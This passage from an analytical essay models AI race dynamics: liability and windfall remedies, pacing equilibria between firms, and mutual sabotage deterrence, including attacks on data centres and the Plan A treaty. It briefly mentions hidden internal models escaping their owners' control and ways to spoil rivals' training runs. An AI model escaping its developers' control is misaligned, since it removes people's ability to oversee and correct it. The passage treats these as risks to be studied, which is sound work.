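Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is a private liability, which only the leader pays. It does not cancel, because the follower has no matching cost. With a liability P that falls due if the AGI proves unsafe, the preemption threshold becomes

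(I + (1 − π)P)/((1 − 2S)π).

In the example with D = 10, a liability of 10 raises the threshold from 10 to 16.7, the old survival threshold. A liability of 20 raises it to 23.3, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players together. Tan calls this the double liability rule. The leader has to face a liability of 2D because each player loses D in a catastrophe.

A court probably could not collect damages after civilisation ended, so developers would have to put up the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. This is stricter than the formula, under which the leader pays only if its system proves unsafe. Because a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose its deposit, it would need to put up only 8 in the example,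 not 20, to have the same incentive.

Even so, nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe. Tan therefore thinks liability would work best for severe but survivable disasters, and that a smaller deposit would still help. Liability also seems better suited to companies than to states. Governments can make a company pay, but no authority can force the United States or China to, and a state that expected to gain supremacy might be willing to forfeit its deposit.

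The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize, for example through a windfall clause like the one Bova and colleagues modelled. The preemption threshold rises from 10 to 20 if the follower gets a quarter of the value and to 50 if it gets 40%, and at an equal split nobody gains by going first.

The share needed to close the suicide region is

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

That comes to 29% when D is 10 and 47% when D is 100. The more dangerous AGI is, the closer the players have to come to an equal split.

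A winner could still break such a pledge, whereas sharing research would remove the advantage of going first while the race is still on. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal case in which every AI company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research affects the safety of all of them, so they choose the same pace as they would under a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they did publish.

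### When haste adds to the danger

The cancellation effect depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. If the rival would take longer and use the time to make its system safer, then deploying first makes a catastrophe more likely. In that case the saviour premium works in reverse. With S = 0, following is at least as good as leading if

(π(rival) − π(self)) × D ≥ π(self) × V − I.

This is the offset condition, with the extra risk coming from the player's own haste. Tan's basic model sets that extra risk to zero.

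Tan's own formula for safety research shows how much a rival's delay could matter. Suppose the leader could deploy now with a 60% chance of safety, while its rival needs another year. If both learn at a rate of 0.3 per year, the rival's system will have a 70% chance of being safe. The leader's preemption threshold is then 11.7 when D is 10 and 27.3 when D is 100. If the rival is only a week behind, the threshold is barely above 10 in both cases. Danger therefore has almost no effect on the threshold in a very close race, but it can still restrain a leader whose rival is far behind.

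In Gan's model, companies always take part of the danger into account. Three companies each decide how much computing power to spend on capability research during a dangerous "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Each company's research adds to the hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. When deciding whether to slow down, a company counts only a third of the hazard its own research adds, because it ignores the harm to the other two.

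Gan measures how much safety a company demands in return for one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the three would accept a delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, meaning the hazard added up over the whole period, by at least 0.25 percentage points. Racing companies demand 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of these, the neglect of harm to the others for another 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. The results differ accordingly:

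| How the companies choose their pace | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|
| They race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each chooses alone, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

In the middle row, the prize seems to account for over 90% of the difference between racing and a common rule. If each company first has to count all the harm from its own research, the prize accounts for only 39%. The prize and the uncounted harm reinforce each other, because a company that bears a third of the danger is easier to tempt with a prize.

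These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot show that companies would race this fast, but it can show whether danger slows them down. When Gan assumes a 25% risk at full speed, a much weaker contest is enough to keep the companies racing, and they demand only 1.7 points for a month of delay. If the prize stayed fixed, so that they still demanded 1.7 points when the risk was 75%, the greater danger would slow them dramatically. By Gan's figures, they would spend between 0.33% and 3.1% of their computing power on research instead of half.

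In the models where danger can restrain a player even when its rival is racing, that player can affect the risk. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, assume that a state that pauses builds a safe system. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the hazard depends on how far ahead of safety research the more advanced firm is. That firm can lower the hazard by slowing down, and if the hazard is high enough, it gains by doing so for a while even if its rival never stops.

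### What the loser keeps

Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because AGI would let the winner dominate every field. This may be too pessimistic for competition between companies, where followers have often caught up within months. If the follower could expect a quarter of the value, the suicide region in the example would disappear for any D below 7.5.

But the formula gives the loser 0, the same as if AGI had never existed, and for states this may be too optimistic. Tan describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty. If being dominated gives the loser −10 instead, the preemption threshold in the example falls from 10 to 0, and the players race for an AGI whose only value to them is protection from each other.

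### When the rival might hold back

Tan's most important assumption is that the rival will deploy. Tan compares leading with following, and a player can follow only if its rival deploys, so the comparison leaves out the case where neither does.

Suppose that this is worth 0 to both, and that if both try to deploy, each has an equal chance of being first and only the winner pays the cost. With AGI worth 20 and the other numbers as before, the payoffs to either player are:

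| What the player and its rival do | Payoff when D = 10 | Payoff when D = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| The player deploys, its rival holds back | 2 | −34 |
| Both try to deploy first | −1 | −37 |
| The player holds back, its rival deploys | −4 | −40 |

If the rival deploys, trying to deploy first scores 3 points more than holding back, whether D is 10 or 100. This is the cancellation effect, which also appears in Abraham and colleagues' model. If the rival holds back, however, deploying alone gains 2 points when D is 10 but loses 34 when D is 100, so the larger danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

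The suicide region is therefore a coordination game as seen by a player that expects the worst of its rival. When S and I are both 0, the leader's payoff turns negative once the chance of doom exceeds V/(V + D), which is exactly the threshold for a feasible agreement in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. That essay and Tan's paper draw opposite lessons from the same range of payoffs because they make different assumptions about what the rival will do.

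Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have yet to choose, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and each player assumes its rival will accelerate. Many people in the industry do talk this way. But two companies can be racing to develop AGI and still decide separately whether to deploy it, and a player can have reason to hold back without being sure its rival will. In the example with D = 100, holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 8% likely to do the same. With D = 20, the rival must be at least 60% likely to do so. As in the RAND model, a greater danger lowers the trust needed to hold back, but it does not deter a player that has no trust at all.

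Tan accepts part of this in discussing verification. If inspections show that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself, so D affects the decision again. Near the end of the race, the same inspections could instead lead a player to rush out an unfinished system because it sees that its rival is about to deploy a finished one.

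## Rivals that watch each other and can slow down

In most of the models so far, each side chooses its pace once and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published in September 2026, two firms can respond to each other throughout the race. Fudenberg and Koh wanted to know when firms that care only about profit would keep AI from advancing faster than safety without a government forcing them to.

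### How the race works

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant rate g. This rate is below 1, and neither firm controls it.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Once it gets ahead of safety, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety, and a pause removes it only once safety has caught up. Because the risk depends only on the leading firm, it does not fall when the follower slows down.

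Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profit at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance together both earn more. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

The analysis centres on two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at speed g. If one falls behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether to wait. A strategy is stable if neither firm could gain by departing from it at any point in the race while the other keeps to it.

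### Three ranges of danger

The hazard may start low and rise as the race goes on, so the paper reduces it to a single number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting from the safety level, worth exactly as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. The main theorem compares this number with two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
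- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Each cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms pace, each gains 1 − g less capability per unit of time than in a race, so their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β), but they avoid the hazard. A firm that breaks away cannot build a lead, because its rival sees this immediately and starts racing too. It can only exchange joint pacing for joint racing, and it has no reason to do so if the hazard is larger than the growth it would gain.

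The higher cutoff applies to a firm that is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. The leader can stay safe for a while by advancing at speed g. But its rival keeps gaining on it, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α in growth without getting a slower rival in return. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard is larger.

If the two firms are level and one is certain to keep racing, the other gains nothing by slowing down, however great the hazard, because its rival would push the frontier past safety anyway. The danger cancels out in Tan's model for the same reason. Racing stops being stable above the higher cutoff only because a firm that is ahead would prefer to slow down, so neither firm can be expected to race in every situation.

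### When AI becomes more valuable

The model can show what happens when value and danger rise together. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, safety advances at half of full speed (g = ½), the discount rate is 3, and time is measured in years. A hazard of 0.9 then means a 59% chance of disaster within a year of racing.

| Gain from own progress, α | Loss from rival's progress, β | Pacing is stable from | Racing is stable up to | Stable at a hazard of 0.9 |
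|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 3 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Racing only |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Racing and pacing |

In the first row, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 times a firm's current annual profit, and an endless race is worth 0.34 times. When α rises to 3, the value of pacing rises to 0.50 and that of racing to 0.53, so two firms that had been pacing would start racing even though AI was no safer than before.

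The hazard has to rise from 0.9 to 1.0 to make pacing stable again, and above 1.5, which means a 78% chance of disaster within a year, to make racing unstable. The minimum hazard for pacing has doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, although α rose by only half, because that cutoff depends on the difference between α and β. If β rises by the same amount as α, as in the third row, pacing remains possible at the old hazard level. It also takes a higher hazard to make racing unstable, since a firm gains more from its own progress against a rival that will not slow down.

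Danger keeps up with AI's growing value better if it grows during the race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit by which AI gets ahead of safety. With α = 2 and β = 1, this gives the same effective hazard of 0.9. Raising α to 3 now lifts the effective hazard to 1.12, just enough to keep pacing stable. Faster growth puts more of the firms' profits in the future, when the race would be most dangerous, so the firms have more to lose. But pacing still fails once α is a little above 3.5.

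At the AI industry's actual growth rates, pacing would be stable only if the danger were high. Suppose two evenly matched firms could expect profits to grow twelvefold in a year at full speed, as Anthropic's revenue recently did, and safety advanced half as fast. A constant hazard would then have to reach 1.24, a 71% chance of disaster within a year, before pacing became stable. The model exaggerates what the firms would give up, because it assumes that such growth lasts forever. That assumption also requires a steep discount rate to keep the value of the firms finite. At a rate of 3, a dollar of profit a year from now is worth only five cents today.

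### Why danger does not settle the outcome

In the middle range, the firms are in a coordination game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the example of a firm that is level with safety and has a lead of 0.1, or about five weeks of full-speed development, when the effective hazard is 0.9 and α is 2. If the leader races, it can expect 0.345 times its current annual profit. If it waits for its rival to catch up and the rival then keeps racing, it can expect only 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, the same formulas give 0.370.

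The leader therefore needs to believe there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will join in. That requires only a little trust, but the hazard does not create that trust.

Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm may be too far ahead to wait for its rival. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a leader that is level with safety will let its rival catch up only if the lead is less than about three and a half months of full-speed development. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about two weeks. This gives the follower another reason to hurry, because the leader becomes less willing to wait as the follower falls further behind.

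A danger that would have kept firms from letting AI get ahead of safety may not make them pause once it is ahead. In the same example with a hazard of 0.9, two level firms would pause for up to six weeks to let safety catch up. If catching up would take longer, they would do better to race on, even if they trusted each other completely, because they would be exposed to the danger throughout the pause while their profits stood still. By the paper's formulas, no constant hazard, however high, would make these firms wait more than about four months, because a very high hazard also makes them unlikely to survive the wait. These times are short partly because of the steep discount rate, but more patient firms would face the same problem.

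### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Rivals give up less by holding back when safety progresses faster. In the second row of the table, where α is 3 and only racing is stable, suppose safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half. The cutoffs fall to 0.5 and 0.75, so at the same hazard of 0.9, pacing is stable and racing is not. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, because AI does not get ahead of safety as quickly. But the smaller sacrifice from pacing matters more, as long as the hazard does not rise at an increasing rate.

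Gan's three-company model gives a less encouraging result. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept their old speed. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, which raises the risk to 66%. Across a range of improvements, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety.

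The results differ because better safety research lowers the danger at every speed in Gan's model, while in the other it raises the highest speed that carries no danger. Companies in Gan's model use some of the added safety to go faster. How safety research would affect a real race depends partly on whether a speed with no danger exists.

Patience helps too, provided the hazard rises as the race continues. With the rising hazard described above and α at 2, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to 1.12, and racing is no longer stable. With a constant hazard, patience doesn't change the cutoffs, because the danger is the same throughout the race.

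### The threat of a future race

Firms can also sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever should the other ever speed up. The threat is credible only if racing is the best reply to a racing rival, so the hazard cannot be too high. When the threat is credible, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to a permanent race at every level of capability the two would reach.

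This condition holds for a wide range of profit functions, including ones in which the prize later grows much larger. Two firms may both prefer pacing today but be unable to agree on it permanently, because one of them would do better to race at some future level of capability. A permanent agreement therefore has to hold even when a firm is most tempted to race, given the danger at that point.

Cooperation between firms does not always mean safety, either. If the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and α is larger than the discount rate and the hazard combined, the firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing ahead while the other waits, than by pacing. The threat of an all-out race keeps each from racing out of turn, but taking turns still carries them past the safety level.

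### How long a firm can hide its progress

We have assumed so far that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In reality, firms finish models long before they release them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported concern inside both companies about models the public had not seen.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps until disaster strikes if both firms race from that point on. The threat of a future race is weaker because the cheater would start it ahead.

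With α = 2 and the other values in the first row of the table, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9 if the lag is no longer than about seven months. Racing in secret for that long would give a firm a lead that raises its profit 36% above what it would earn in a level race, just enough to compensate for the danger. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about one month. Once the hazard reaches the higher cutoff of 1.0, pacing is possible with any lag. But a mutual race is also an equilibrium at any lag and hazard, because neither firm can make the frontier safer by slowing down alone.

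The paper recommends that firms commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside them. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a company must have a new model in public use for at least 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one. This amends Amodei's suggestion that the company should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In the lag model, a waiting period alone slows a firm down but doesn't necessarily show its rivals anything. Patel's amendment would limit how far a firm could build on a model that its rivals had never seen.

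The lag result assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor danger until its release. That is doubtful for a model that helps with AI research, because it could speed up its owner's work or escape its owner's control while still inside the company. Early disclosure would then be even more valuable, because without it a rival would be exposed to a danger it did not know about.

### Doubts about the rival

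Faster detection can also make restraint harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a related game in which two firms each decide when to permanently stop developing AI. Development creates the danger, which ends once both have stopped. Each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops.

In one of their examples, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, the firms can still coordinate on stopping together at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, they can coordinate again.

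The middle case is the worst because each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for proof is too dangerous. When it is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow. But if trust is low enough, the firms race to disaster no matter how quickly they could detect a stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cannot restart once it has stopped, so their result fits the closure of a research programme better than a temporary slowdown. Still, it is a reason not to assume that any improvement in monitoring will help.

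### More firms and different losses

Both models have only two firms. A third could break up a pacing arrangement by pulling ahead of safety on its own, so every firm that could take the lead would have to join. In Gan's model, three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Two companies would spend 11%, with a 53% risk, and four would spend 95%, with an 81% risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when an industry's resources are divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed.

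One firm's restraint may slow the others somewhat. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to going slower. In Gan's calibration, the effect is modest. If one of three companies adopts the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut their research only to 35% of computing power. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% under a common rule.

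The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also know the hazard and the exact level of safety. No real developer can measure safety that precisely. With α = 2, firms that estimated the hazard at 0.4 when it was actually 0.9 would race when they could have paced. Mistakes about the safety level would be harder to undo. In the example where level firms will wait at most six weeks, that wait makes up for only about three weeks of excess development at full speed. If they discovered they had overestimated safety by more than the wait could make up for, they would have no reason to stop.

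The model is too pessimistic about restraint because it assumes that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. It leaves out the value that owners and staff place on their own lives. Suppose each firm also counted the disaster itself as a loss. With α at 3 and a hazard of 0.9, a loss worth just 20 days of profit would make pacing as attractive as racing. With a hazard of 0.5, the loss would have to be worth six months of profit. Liability or concern for human life could therefore make a large difference, as long as the firm's leaders believe the hazard is real.

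The absence of a decisive victory, by contrast, makes restraint easier to sustain in the model. A follower always keeps some profit and can catch up if the leader slows down, so the threat to race in response can deter a firm from breaking away. If a short lead could shut the rival out for good, racing in response would come too late. The rival would have to act before the leader finished, and it might try to sabotage the leader's project instead of racing.

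## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that cannot catch up with a rival's AI project may still be able to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They named their theory mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

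A state that makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it succeeds and keeps control of the system. If it loses control, the system could threaten everyone's survival. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they think its makers are competent. A state that expects rivals to try to stop it has less reason to start.

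Sabotage is a private danger, so it doesn't cancel out of the decision to race, whereas a catastrophe does in Tan's model. Rivals also have more reason to sabotage a project when a monopoly on superintelligence would be worth more to its owner, because everyone else then stands to lose more. Sabotage therefore looks like the best candidate for a danger that grows as fast as the value of AI.

### From espionage to air strikes

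Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to begin with espionage, to find out what a rival is building and where. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its makers expected. If that isn't enough, a state could openly use cyberattacks to cut off a data centre's power or cooling. The last steps are physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think will probably be unnecessary, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

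Milder sabotage carries less risk of war, but it is also a weaker deterrent. If a government blames a failed training run on a software bug, it loses time but doesn't learn that its rivals punish such projects.

American strategists now discuss the same options. *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, examines how AGI could change the competition between the United States and China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes considers what the United States might do if China were ahead. According to Wilkins, Stokes suggests that a cyberattack on China's systems might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but also considers bombing its data centres.

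Hendrycks and colleagues go further and claim that MAIM already describes the strategic situation, because the major powers know how to sabotage AI projects and would find it relatively easy. The evidence that they have this ability is much better than the evidence that anyone is holding back as a result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2% of the country's GDP. These companies don't seem to fear for their data centres. A defender of MAIM could answer that nobody has yet made a bid for dominance, so rivals have had no reason to attack. That may be true, but then the absence of attacks so far is no evidence that the threat works.

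### Keeping the threat limited

The theory includes several measures to make such a standoff less dangerous. States should make clear to each other how they would respond to a threatening project, so nobody mistakes a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a war. They should improve their cyber capabilities so they don't have to resort to missiles, and put large data centres far from cities in case they do. Inspections, perhaps done partly by AI, would help them tell an attempt to build superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

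Inspections matter for deterrence as well as safety, because the threat of sabotage deters a state only if it believes that holding back will protect it. If a state expects a 60% chance of sabotage when it races and a 50% chance when it holds back, only the difference of ten percentage points counts in the offset condition, however much damage an attack would do. In Root's basic game of mutual sabotage, the threat gives neither side a reason to hold back.

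Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to end eventually, but hope it will give states time to agree on developing superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with a negotiated division of the benefits. All of this depends on states being able to detect a dangerous project, agree on what counts as one and attack it without starting a larger war.

### How often sabotage has to work

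Suppose the prize is worth 100 to a state and its project costs 20. If sabotage succeeds, the state loses the prize and suffers a further loss of 50. With p as the chance that sabotage succeeds, the state can expect

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 50 − 20.

This is negative if p is above 80/150, or about 53%. If the prize doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, p has to be above 180/250, or 72%. As the prize grows further, the required success rate approaches 100%.

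The rival makes a calculation of its own. Suppose it would lose as much from the project's success as the state would gain, and that attacking would cost it 40 through retaliation and lost trade. It gains by attacking if p times the prize is more than 40. If both sides make the same estimate of p, the thresholds are:

| Prize | The rival attacks if p is above | The threat deters the project if p is above |
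|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 40% | 53% |
| 200 | 20% | 72% |
| 400 | 10% | 84% |

When p lies between the two thresholds, the state starts the project and the rival attacks it. That range widens from 13 percentage points to 52 when the prize doubles, and to 74 when it doubles again. If sabotage works 60% of the time, for example, the threat of it stops the state from starting the project when the prize is 100. When the prize is 200, the rival is more eager to attack, but the state starts the project anyway. A larger prize can make sabotage more common and deterrence less effective.

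A larger loss from sabotage could offset a larger prize. If the prize doubles, the loss has to rise from 50 to 137.5 to keep the required success rate at 53%. A rival with more to fear might also spend more on sabotage and so improve its odds, but the state has just as much reason to spend more on protection.

The result also depends on whether a successful attack ends the project or only delays it. Suppose the state can rebuild and still expect 40% of the prize. Sabotage then has to work 73% of the time to deter a project with a prize of 100. With a prize of 200, even sabotage that is certain to succeed would not deter the state, because it would still expect to collect 80, more than the 70 it would lose from the damage and the cost of the project.

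### Osirak and Stuxnet

The attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran give some idea of what sabotage can achieve. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not begun operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Only the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

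The delay is hard to estimate because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with the reactor. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Iraq had no weapons programme to delay when the reactor was bombed in 1981.

Stuxnet, malicious software that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its 9,000 centrifuges around the beginning of 2010. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the attack had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Some experts thought the delay was shorter, since Iran kept enriching uranium and its output recovered. Iran also expanded its own cyber forces, and in 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians with attacks on American banks and a dam.

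Both attacks damaged their intended targets, but neither government gave up. In the example above, this corresponds to a high p and a good chance of rebuilding, and under those conditions deterrence fails if the prize is large. Two famous cases are not enough to establish a success rate.

Delay may matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons, however. A state that gets a nuclear bomb two years late still has the bomb, but an AI developer delayed by two years could lose its entire lead, possibly to the saboteur. A state can use sabotage to win a race as well as to stop one, and a government that suspects its rival of trying to win would have little reason to respond to an attack with restraint.

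### Attacks on data centres

AI projects are in some ways easier to find and hit than nuclear ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in a July 2026 interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. These buildings cannot move, and most are above ground and hard to conceal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* notes that they are also expensive and slow to replace.

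Armed forces have attacked data centres in at least two wars since Hendrycks and colleagues published their theory. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later.

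In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to the internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on data centres in Ukraine. The attacks disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. A few days later, Ukraine hit a data centre that the bank Sberbank was building. Drones also struck a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, the largest data centre in Russia, and knocked parts of it offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Yandex could take a long time to recover because its supercomputers use American chips that Russia will struggle to replace. A state with good access to chips would recover faster.

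These attacks are strong evidence that cheap weapons can disable a data centre for months, but weaker evidence for MAIM, because the attackers were already at war and were not trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Ukrainian strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race. The historian OBrien (2026) predicts in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that data centres will also become targets in conflicts short of war. If so, the threat would become more credible, but a state that attacks data centres for many reasons is also less likely to spare one whose owner has slowed its AI development.

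The threat may already be influencing where companies build. Before the war, officials boasted that OpenAI would be the first tenant of a five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but MSN reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September. A company can respond to the danger by moving its data centre to a safer country, without holding back AI.

### What survives an attack

A state could protect its project by building the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. American companies now spend more than that every year, so the expense looks less prohibitive than it did in 2025, but the lost time would still matter in a race. An underground site also would not stop a hacker or a disloyal engineer.

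Copying is much cheaper. A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that its owner can store in several places. After the strikes in the Gulf, Amazon could not recover data that existed only at two of its damaged sites, but most of its customers restored their services from copies elsewhere. Model weights could be restored in the same way. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a state could save its weights and algorithmic discoveries just before an attack. It would then have a head start when both sides rebuilt.

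Weights are of little use without enough chips to run them, so destroying data centres would still set the owner back a long way. But this advantage for the attacker may shrink as chips and algorithms improve each year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that university-scale hardware may eventually be enough to train systems that now require data centres the size of cities. A few hidden computers could then be enough to continue a dangerous project. Sabotage might therefore become less likely to succeed as AI becomes more valuable.

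Civilian dependence on AI can both strengthen and weaken the threat of sabotage. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), AI agents already manage complex tasks in banking, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and emergency response. This dependence makes destroying the data centres that run them a heavier penalty for a state that defects, which strengthens deterrence. But the attack would also harm many civilians and make retaliation more likely, so the rival might not dare to carry out the threat.

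### A treaty that exposes both sides to attack

MAIM relies on rivals finding and attacking a project that its owner tries to protect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that the United States and China make their data centres easy for each other to destroy. Its scenario, Plan A, is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

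First, both countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario. A state that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with those chips. The two countries then move the chips they have traced to data centres that both can audit. Developers also publish their research, which reduces the prize because no company or country can build up a large secret lead.

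Kokotajlo's plan would enforce a deal between the United States and China through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that he chose these locations so that a country could destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's own territory and starting a war.

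In terms of the earlier example, Plan A is meant to push p close to 100%. It also makes the penalty grow, since the countries have more to lose with every data centre they add. Both changes help offset a larger prize, which ordinary sabotage doesn't do.

Unfortunately, the plan also increases what a country could gain by breaking the deal. It pauses software progress, but computing power keeps growing, by about 100 times between 2030 and 2033 and by another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. By this estimate, a country that broke the deal in 2033 could go through an "intelligence explosion", a period of rapid self-improvement, 25 times as fast as in 2030, and one that broke it in 2040 could do so about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year might then take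 less than a day, leaving the other side almost no time to respond.

Forethought is most worried that if one country broke the deal, the other would choose not to respond at all. If the United States broke it, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would have to expect to lose its own. It could instead keep them and join the race. Losing the data centres on both sides would also leave China further behind. In Plan A, China has about half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but each country keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, and China's reserve is only a tenth the size of the American one. China would therefore carry out the threat only if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than it feared losing the race.

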